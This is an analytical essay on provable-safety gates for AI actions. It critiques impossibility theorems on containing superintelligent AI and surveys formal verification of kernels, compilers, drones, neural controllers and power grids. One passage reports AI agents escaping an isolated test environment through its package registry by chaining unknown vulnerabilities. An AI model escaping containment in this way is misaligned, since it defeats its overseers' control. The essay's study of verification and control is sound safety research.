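A proof can also be missing because the model includes outcomes that cannot happen. Suppose the family's first-choice hotel might cancel, so the agent wants to keep a second hotel on standby. Each booking is capped at 1,100 euros. The standby booking takes effect only if the first hotel cancels and gives up its right to charge, so the family can never pay more than 1,100 euros. But the payment model treats the two bookings as independent, so in the model both hotels can charge and the total can reach 2,200 euros. Even a perfect prover could not prove that spending stays within 2,000 euros, because that claim is false in the model.

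This problem is often easier to fix than a missing proof of Goldbach's conjecture. A solver can display the case that blocks the proof, two charges of 1,100 euros, and an engineer can see that it is impossible. Once the engineer adds the cancellation rule to the model, the proof is easy. But somebody now has to take responsibility for that rule, because if the first hotel's software sometimes charges customers after a cancellation, a plan that can cost the family 2,200 euros will pass the check.

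The designers therefore face a trade-off, because a less conservative model passes more safe actions but is more likely to leave out something real. Theorems about halting don't describe this trade-off. The choice depends on evidence about hotels, which better provers don't provide.

When nobody can define a harm, a prover has no formal statement of safety to work on, not even a false one that could be corrected. For example, nobody has a formula for "this advertising campaign will not damage public trust".

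### What the impossibility papers prove

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether program R will harm humans when given input D, and a function Control(R, D), which blocks R in exactly those cases. Their theorem, that no program can compute Harm for every R and D, is correct. But they define containment as requiring a control strategy that blocks the machine when it would do harm and allows it otherwise, so the theorem doesn't rule out a gate that blocks every harmful action and some safe ones as well.

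The claim that in practice one must accept some errors, however rare, is true if refusing a safe action counts as an error. But all the errors can be refusals of safe actions, in which case no harmful action is allowed.

They extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. These assumptions are not enough, because a machine could run any program in a compartment with no access to the harmful operation, and a short proof would show that nothing in the compartment can trigger it. The theorem applies to machines that let an arbitrary program determine whether the harm happens. CSER similarly objects that engineers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that solving real problems does not require it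 to.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that restricted programs would be useless for epidemics, poverty or climate change, because a machine that tackles these problems needs a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. The claim about language is weak, since many programs written in a general language are easy to verify. The claim about input is stronger, but the difficulty there is modelling the world, and a theorem about halting adds little to that.

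We can learn little about individual cases from an undecidability theorem, as one of their own examples shows. They mention about 40 tiny machines, each with only five internal states. Researchers believed these machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method for such questions exists.

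In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system that judges programs can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. In their terms, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It is human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

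In the simplest version, a program queries the system on whether the program itself always halts. If the answer is yes, the program loops forever; otherwise it halts at once. An accurate system cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program halts. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore conclude that the program halts, but the system itself can never give that answer.

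The proof is sound, but it defines human-level reasoning so strictly that missing a single problem counts as failure. The problem the system misses is a program about the system itself. A second checker that accepted the first one's accuracy as an axiom could certify that program, but it would miss a different one. A human expert would fail in the same way on a program that could consult the expert and do the opposite of what the expert said. The theorem is therefore compatible with a gate that passes every safe action anyone actually wants to take.

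Gumbau Mezquita makes the broadest claims of the three papers, including that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast for all programs, even on finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive checking works in principle for a single fixed machine, but shows that the worst cases take too long if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. For all finite machines together, the argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list every statement that is true in all finite structures. But a gate usually has to check one action on known equipment, and many statements about machines of every size have proofs by induction.

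The other main claim concerns systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. This conclusion does not follow, because it again treats the lack of a method that works for every system as an obstacle to certifying each one.

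A small counterexample meets the theorem's conditions. Call a system safe if it answers every input with an even number. If a system gives the same answer to inputs 0 and 1, the rewriting rule adds 2 to all its answers. Otherwise, the rule produces a system that never answers. This rule makes some safe systems unsafe. But a system that starts by answering 0 to everything will next answer 2 to everything, then 4, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every rewrite, and an easy induction proves that it is always safe.

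### Can designers avoid the problem?

Omohundro responds to objections based on the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved. They can avoid loops with no known limit on their iterations, put dangerous operations behind a single checked routine, and write the proof together with the code. The loop-free packet filters of the 1990s worked this way. Kang and Kim also recommend that anyone building a system with an AI agent plan for a safety proof from the start instead of looking for one afterwards.

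This is a good answer to the theorems. Pérez-Acle states formally that such a gate needs a checkable list that includes every program it has to allow and no harmful ones. The gate doesn't need to recognise every safe program. If the family needs only a few kinds of bookings and payments, the designers can make sure all of them are on the list.

But a crude list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle tried a rule that admits only models in which the forbidden action never appears. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A hand-built system could do much better, but its designers would have to do the work that the crude rule avoids.

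Pérez-Acle also suggests requiring programs to do something visible instead of forbidding them from ever doing something. One such requirement is "Obtain a signed approval before writing to the database", because once the approval is on record, nothing that happens later can undo it. This is weaker than a prohibition, because somebody can approve a harmful change.

The design reply works less well once an action affects things that the designers did not build. Suppose an agent sends a correctly formatted request to another company's server, and an undiscovered bug makes the server delete its customers' records. The agent's designers can prove that the request follows the published format, but not that the records will survive, because they don't have the server's code. If their model allows the server to do anything, they can't prove that any request is safe. If they assume that the server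 handles every valid request correctly, the proof is easy, but the assumption is false.

Rivers, immune systems and crowds have no code to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more cautious, and says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Even if we knew the laws that govern every particle in a river, a proof about a chemical spill would also need limits on the river's present state and a calculation that someone could finish. Engineers usually rely on simplified models and measurements instead.

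Designers can still narrow the gap by building a barrier. They may be unable to prove that a microbe is harmless, but they might be able to prove that a container's control system never opens both doors at once. That proof covers a machine they designed, and whether the microbe is harmful matters only if it has another way out. Kang and Kim point out the same weakness in software barriers, which control only what passes through them. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A proof about the barrier would have had to cover the registry too.

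## What has formal verification guaranteed about software?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Software ought to be the easiest case for a proof requirement, because a program's text largely determines what it will do. Engineers have verified substantial programs since the 2000s, and professional attackers and testers have tried to break several of them.

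### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that isolates the programs on a computer so that a faulty or hostile one can't interfere with the rest. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the first proof in 2009. They wrote a specification of about 4,900 lines describing what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the kernel, 8,700 lines of C code, never does anything the specification rules out.

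The proof matches each step of the C code to a step the specification allows. For example, the specification lets the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, pick any program that is ready to run, while the C code searches a set of queues for the ready program with the highest priority. The researchers defined when a state of the C code corresponds to a state in the specification. They then proved that from any pair of corresponding states, each step of the C code has a matching step in the specification that leads to another corresponding pair. By induction, the correspondence holds however long the kernel runs.

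The kernel therefore can't crash or get stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. The model lets user programs change any memory they can access, in any way, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the compiled code matches the C and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

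The seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Roughly 9 of those went into general methods and tools, and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year. But the work on the C code also uncovered 144 defects, many of them simple typing mistakes, while earlier use of the kernel had found only 16.

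seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the system that are trusted without proof, including about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that some are missing. For instance, a program might learn something from how long an operation takes.

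The seL4 developers see the proof's list of assumptions as an advantage, because people can examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is fair, but some of the assumptions are hard to examine, such as the assumption that the hardware works correctly.

### Rowhammer, a fault outside the model

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed into rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that accessing the same row many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a Linux computer.

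Suppose programs A and B run on a verified kernel, and A has no permission to write to B's memory. The proof guarantees that the kernel never lets A write there. But on some memory chips, A can flip a bit in B's memory by reading its own memory repeatedly and very fast. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it, which is false for these chips.

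The seL4 developers say that their predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Rowhammer is a more serious security problem because an attacker can use it to flip bits on purpose.

Engineers could add the effect to the model. If accessing a row of memory can change the rows next to it, the kernel could leave an empty row between programs, and someone could prove that it always does. But in 2021, Google researchers flipped bits two rows away, so a model that covered only adjacent rows would also have been wrong. Researchers could discover this only by experimenting on memory chips, not by studying the proof.

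### Attacks on verified aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a more direct test. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles and had professional hackers, known as the red team, attack the vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that before the rebuild, the red team had six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They cut off the operator of a small quadcopter in flight and flew it themselves.

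The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about the new version:

- It is memory safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the aircraft.

The red team got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

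In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the aircraft's computers into two partitions. One held the verified code, and the other ran Linux with unverified camera software. They gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The red team destroyed the camera application during a flight but couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. They also failed against a similar design on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots.

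The partition matters because attackers can break into an aircraft's systems through its camera. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an attack on an unprotected quadcopter in which hackers exploited a flaw in the camera's software, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the aircraft back to their own base.

These tests are strong evidence that the partition worked, but they don't show how much the proofs contributed. The researchers had also given the quadcopter a better processor, a new software design and security features that the original lacked. The first rebuilt version had only about 80% of the original's satellite navigation functions, which left less to attack. An unverified rewrite with the same changes might have stopped some of the attacks. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and prohibited attacks on it. Radio jamming could still cut the operator off, because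 the third proof covers only messages that arrive.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so if the compiler is faulty, what was proved about the original program may not hold for those instructions. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA therefore built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program does.

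Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, they compiled each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. For the comparison to be fair, every program had to have exactly one correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard defines no result.

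"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found in three years of testing. Every compiler tested, including the partly verified CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of CompCert's bugs were in the front end, which prepared programs for the verified stages and had no proof of its own. One of them made CompCert compare −1 with a small positive number incorrectly. Two more bugs came from the model of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had expected the next tool in the chain to reject numbers that were too large, and it did.

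Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, although they had found bugs in these stages in every other compiler they tested.

Ordinary compilers later improved. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million random programs through CompCert and found no errors, but the same programs exposed only one mistranslation in GCC, a widely used unverified compiler. In a second run of a million, he detected no mistakes by either compiler. By this measure, years of testing and repair had brought GCC close to CompCert. CompCert's proof still gives it an advantage on programs unlike any that Csmith generates, which in 2011 included all programs that use recursion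 or numbers with a decimal point.

### Where the bugs were in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers share data over a network and have to keep it consistent even if messages go missing or machines crash. The rules they follow are called a protocol, and programmers often get these rules wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems by disrupting the network and the file storage. They found 16 bugs:

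| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The shim is the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. Verdi's shim treated each read from the network as a whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. Another flaw in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside an ordinary request, after which the server gave wrong answers. Chapar's shim relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but it sent messages by a method that does not guarantee this.

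Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs. One could do so if the operating system sent the tool a signal while it was working. A gate that used a checker with this fault might approve an action that had no valid proof.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study and looked specifically for protocol mistakes in the verified systems, but found none. They found many such mistakes among the known bugs in mature unverified systems. Verification therefore seems to have removed the errors it was aimed at.

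CompCert's bugs were in similar places, in unverified code next to the verified part and in an incomplete model. This is partly unavoidable, because if a proof is valid, any failure must come from one of its assumptions. But the assumptions also covered whole operating systems, and the 16 bugs were in interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines. The evidence for a general pattern is still limited. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems and excluded bugs in the operating system and the hardware, so they would not have found anything like Rowhammer.

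Verified software still needs testing, especially at its interfaces with other software. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these interfaces that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* goes too far in reporting that formal methods remove the need for debugging. For a gate that checks an agent's bookings, the first thing to test would be the gate's descriptions of how hotels and payment providers behave.

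### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Few people used to be able to do formal verification. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Computer-checked proofs were also small by present standards. Georges Gonthier's landmark 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, described in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), ran to about 60,000 lines.

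Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. That is more than 200 times the length of Gonthier's proof. Line counts are only a rough guide to a proof's difficulty, but they show how much AI can write and a computer can check.

Nobody has to read all the lines of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

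Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest application of formal verification to software so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

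Each of these proofs covers only one small test program, which passes arbitrary data to a library's functions and is compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V. Programmers had already written these test programs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such programs on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, a method called fuzzing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether the program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input under 64 MB. They rely on a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system.

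The proof establishes far more than fuzzing can, since the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits. But it doesn't cover library functions that the test program never calls, a different program that calls the same functions in another order, or the code compiled for another kind of processor. The output can also be wrong, since an image library that turned every photograph black would pass as long as it never crashed.

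The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that in this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also reports that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 instructions.

seL4's 20 person-years are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is a much stronger property than never crashing. Even so, no team of human experts could have covered 123 libraries at seL4's rate.

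If proofs become easy to produce, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to specifications for this reason. In the seL4 project, writing the main specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of the time spent on the proof. If an AI system could produce the proof in a week, writing the specification would be most of the work.

This problem didn't arise for the 123 libraries, because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every program and the test programs already existed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows RFC 1950, a public standard for compressed data in which engineers had defined the correct behaviour decades earlier. Most programs have no such document, and nobody has written one for open-ended requests such as booking a nice holiday.

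Writing proofs can also improve the specification. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, the researchers made about 500 changes to two levels of specification, roughly half of them to correct bugs in the design. When a program doesn't match its specification, either may be wrong. An AI prover can report the mismatch, but if it resolves the mismatch by weakening the specification, it may prove something nobody wanted.

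### Secure is not the same as harmless

These proofs mostly protect a program from the rest of the world. A proof requirement for high-risk actions has to protect the rest of the world from the program, which is a different mathematical problem. Let *P* be the program and *E* its environment, meaning everything it interacts with. Security and harmlessness then require different statements:

- **Security:** for every *E* in the model, *P* keeps its own properties when the two run together.
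- **Harmlessness:** for every *E* in the model, *E* keeps the properties that people care about when the two run together.

For security, a very crude model of the environment may be enough. The seL4 researchers didn't need to know which programs people would run, because their model could allow those programs to do anything within their own memory. The same approach fails for harmlessness, because no request to another company's server is provably harmless if the model allows the server to do anything.

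Critics of provable safety object that a proof of harmlessness would have to encode every other system the program might touch, including those systems' undiscovered bugs. Checking each message separately isn't enough, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger a fault that no single request would. The prover would need the exact code of every server the program could reach and a definition of harm for each one.

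One answer is to divide the work of proving safety. Some of the HACMS tools gave each component a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees. If every server's owner proved that the server could withstand any sequence of requests, someone sending requests would have nothing to prove about it. AI makes proofs less expensive to write, so this is more realistic than it was, and it is probably the best answer available for software. But it shifts the burden of proof from the party that wants to act to the potential victims, and any server without such a proof remains exposed. It also doesn't help when the action could harm people or rivers rather than software.

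Even a perfectly secure system can do harm on its owner's orders. The HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter's motor controller eventually acts on every valid command it receives. If the rightful operator orders the quadcopter to fly into a crowd, this proof guarantees that the controller will act on the order. The programme later added a geofence, a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. This limits what the aircraft can do to others, as long as its sensors report the right position and its motors respond.

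## What can be proved about machines and infrastructure?

To prove that a geofence keeps an aircraft inside an area, engineers need to know how far the aircraft travels after the monitor orders it to turn back. That distance depends on wind, weight and motors, none of which appear in the program's code, so engineers describe them with equations of motion. They can prove theorems about these equations, but the theorems apply to the real aircraft only if the equations describe it accurately.

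### Proving where a machine can go

One method, reachability analysis, starts from every state a machine might be in now and computes every state it could reach. A state is a set of numbers, such as a position and a speed. The machine is safe in the model if none of those reachable states is harmful.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The brakes come on after 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the speedometer is accurate only to within 1 m/s, the calculation must use 21 m/s, which raises the stopping distance to 54.6 metres. The car would still stop before reaching an obstacle 55 metres away.

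Simple arithmetic is enough to find the worst case for a car on a straight road. For an aircraft in gusty wind, software usually can't compute the exact set of reachable states, so it computes a simpler shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain them all. A safety proof based on the box is still valid, but the box also contains states that the aircraft can't reach, and the number of these tends to grow with each step of the calculation. After enough steps, the box may include a harmful state that the aircraft can't reach, and the proof then fails even though the aircraft is safe.

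A barrier certificate avoids following the motion at all. It is a function *B* that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or less in every state where the machine may start.
- *B* is greater than zero in every harmful state.
- *B* never increases as the machine moves, whatever disturbances the model allows.

A machine that starts with a value at or below zero can then never reach a harmful state. This is the same idea as the invariant for the panel of 300 switches, applied to quantities that change continuously.

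For the braking car, let *v* be its speed and *d* the distance left to the obstacle. A suitable function is

*B* = *v*²/10 − *d*,

which is the distance the car still needs minus the distance it has. If the car has passed the obstacle's position, *d* is negative and *B* is positive, as the second condition requires. If the brakes slow the car at a rate *b*, then *B* changes at the rate *v*(1 − *b*/5), which is never positive as long as *b* is at least 5. The first condition requires at least 40 metres when braking begins, so with the reaction time the car again needs 50.

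On ice, *b* might be only 2. *B* then rises at the rate 0.6*v*, and the third condition fails. The car needs 10 + 400/4 = 110 metres to stop, and if it has only 50, it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The original proof is still valid, and a proof checker would still accept it, because it shows only that a car braking at 5 m/s² or more stops within 50 metres.

The designers could assume ice at all times and make the car keep 110 metres of clear road ahead, which would be unworkable in city traffic. Or they could have the car measure the road's grip and adjust the distance, but then the proof relies on the sensor.

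### Proofs about neural networks that control machines

Such methods can also prove some properties of neural networks, including those in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks to give nearly the same advice in under three megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, describes a solver that they used to check these networks. Each network has 300 artificial neurons, and for any input each neuron is either active or inactive. That allows up to 2^300 patterns, as many as the switch panel has states. The solver kept the work manageable by considering a neuron's two cases separately only where the proof needed it. For 42 of the networks, it proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of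 distance and speed, the network never advises that no manoeuvre is needed.

This theorem is about the advice, and two aircraft can still collide after good advice. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues modelled the flight itself for a related system, ACAS X, and proved in which situations its advice keeps aircraft apart. They assumed that the aircraft respond to the advice as intended and have no mechanical faults.

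Neural networks can also serve as certificates. Finding a suitable *B* by hand is easy for a car but very hard for a robot with many joints, so researchers train a network to be the function *B*. A verifier then searches for a state where one of the conditions fails. If it finds one, the training program adds that state to its examples and retrains the network. Training checks only a sample of states, so the network is not a certificate until the verifier has proved that the conditions hold in every state.

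Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong and colleagues used this approach in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025). They trained controllers together with a Lyapunov function, a related kind of certificate that proves a machine will settle into a chosen state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Their verifier ran up to 10,000 times faster than an older general-purpose solver, and they could certify sets of starting states at least five times larger than earlier methods could.

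Certificates like these suit a gate well because nobody has to trust the network that produced them. But every method described so far assumes the equations of motion are correct. A faster verifier would certify the 50-metre car sooner, but the car could still slide on ice if the equations don't account for it.

### Six levels of world model

The source of the equations therefore matters as much as the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The right-hand column here applies their levels to the car.

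| Level | World model | What it might be for a car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | A driving network trained on recordings from dry roads |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that predicts where the car will be in a second |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested by whether they give enough weight to models that people have made | A system that proposes many braking models and rates the textbook one as likely |
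| 3 | Models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that human experts have fully audited | A model of tyres and road surfaces that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Limits on braking derived from the physics of rubber and ice |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never sends "brake" and "accelerate" together |

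At level 4, a "sound abstraction" is a simpler model in which everything physics allows has a counterpart. The seL4 researchers proved the same kind of match between their C code and its specification. Current physical theories may be inaccurate under extreme conditions, so Dalrymple and colleagues would add a clause to the specification requiring the system to stay within conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. They expect the amount of computation to be one of the main obstacles and suggest building the model in layers, just as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

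One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. They also think engineers who write a model by hand, for a setting they know or control, can reach level 4 or 5. This seems too generous for most machines. The figure of 5 m/s² for the car comes from tests of tyres on roads rather than from the laws of physics, so a braking model that relies on it belongs at level 3.

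### Is known physics enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that nobody will soon have models good enough to support strong proofs about the dangers people worry about most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design for errors under every permitted input. Their proof did not cover the descent, or a short circuit in the same computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

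Safety is harder to prove for the DNA synthesizer in Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto, which would run only with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

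Running a simulation also requires knowing the starting state of everything in it. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that some of the necessary facts, such as the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is toxic, can't be deduced from physics alone. They would infer these facts from observations and allow for the uncertainty.

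Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect proof. The buyer of a synthesizer would still have to establish that the machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Dickson expects this to require intensive, continuous inspection. Software is easier to check because a gate can read a program and compute from its text what the proof must show, as Necula's kernel did, whereas nobody can read a machine's wiring that way.

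Omohundro answered that physics is better understood than Dickson suggests. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for every experiment at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, outside extreme places such as the surroundings of black holes. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Each branch of engineering has its own precise models, built on this physics and supported by experiments. Researchers have begun to write some of these models in Lean.

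Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring is a good reply to the claim that a proof always needs a full simulation. The total energy *E* never increases, so the weight can never stretch a spring of stiffness *k* further than √(2*E*/*k*), however long it swings. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres. Energy acts here as a barrier function. This method helps only where someone has found such a quantity, and nobody has found one for a virus in a human body.

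Oliver Habryka doubted that the layers of physics connect in the way Omohundro needs. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they often take the numbers from measurements at the larger scale instead of deriving them from the smaller one. Where they lack a good model, they overbuild until the unknown effect no longer matters. Habryka's example is that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under high pressure. Others in the discussion replied that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and why it is small enough to ignore.

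Both sides can be right about physics, because neither describes everything a proof requires. A proof must include a proved limit on the error at every layer, from atoms up to the machine. In practice, engineers use safety margins for the same purpose, but they set the size of those margins from experience. A world model built on such margins can be very reliable without reaching level 4.

Omohundro pointed out that the world's roughly five million bridges rarely fail. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean, and an AI system could then prove that a bridge it designed follows them. Critics objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a flaw that the rules don't mention. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful AI adversary. He wants proofs that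 cover every attack open to a stated class of attackers, though somebody would have to list those attacks.

Omohundro offered the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge as a case for provable design. The bridge fell in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck a pier, killing six people. A critic asked how anyone would prove that the ship keeps its power, arguing that this is impossible with a model at the level of basic physics and trivial with a circuit diagram, which assumes that the power supply never fails. Omohundro conceded that nobody can rule out physical failures, and proposed limiting their probability and the damage they do.

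Omohundro ended up defending a more modest DNA synthesizer than the manifesto's. It would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority, and it would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers could come much closer to proving that it behaves this way, since they design the chip that checks the signature. But the proof would no longer show that the DNA is harmless. A committee would have to judge that, and the machine would enforce its decision.

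### A power grid on paper

Power grids look like a promising case for proof. People designed them, the physics is well known, and operators already calculate the effects of an action before they take it.

Suppose two lines, each with a capacity of 60 MW, together carry 100 MW from a wind farm to a city, and an operator wants to disconnect one for repairs. The other line would then have to carry all 100 MW, which is 40 MW over its capacity. The operator therefore can't prove that every line stays within its capacity, and a gate that requires this proof would block the disconnection. If the wind farm first reduced its output to 60 MW, the operator could prove that the remaining line would stay within its capacity.

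Real operators follow a stricter rule, known as N−1, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Under this rule, the two lines were already carrying too much before any repair was proposed, because a fault on either would have overloaded the other. The rule limits their combined load to 60 MW. A grid with 1,000 components needs 1,000 such calculations for each proposed action, which a computer can manage without much difficulty. Checking every possible pair of failures would take almost 500,000.

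An overload can spread through protection relays, devices that disconnect equipment before it is damaged. Suppose three lines, each with a limit of 60 MW, share a city's 150 MW load. If one fails, the other two carry 75 MW each, their relays disconnect them, and the city loses power, even though every relay has worked as intended and protected its own line. A proof about the whole grid must therefore include the relays and their settings.

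### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and that the grid had passed the operators' N−1 calculations throughout the morning.

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel found no single root cause, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage. The panel's simplified chart of causes includes lines carrying too little power, but no overloaded lines.

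Alternating-current grids carry reactive power as well as the power that does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields, and a surplus raises the local voltage. A line both produces and absorbs reactive power. As Bialek (2026) explains, production depends on the square of the voltage, which hardly changes, while absorption depends on the square of the current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, and the surplus raises the voltage. A gate that checked only line loading would register the lower current as an increase in safety.

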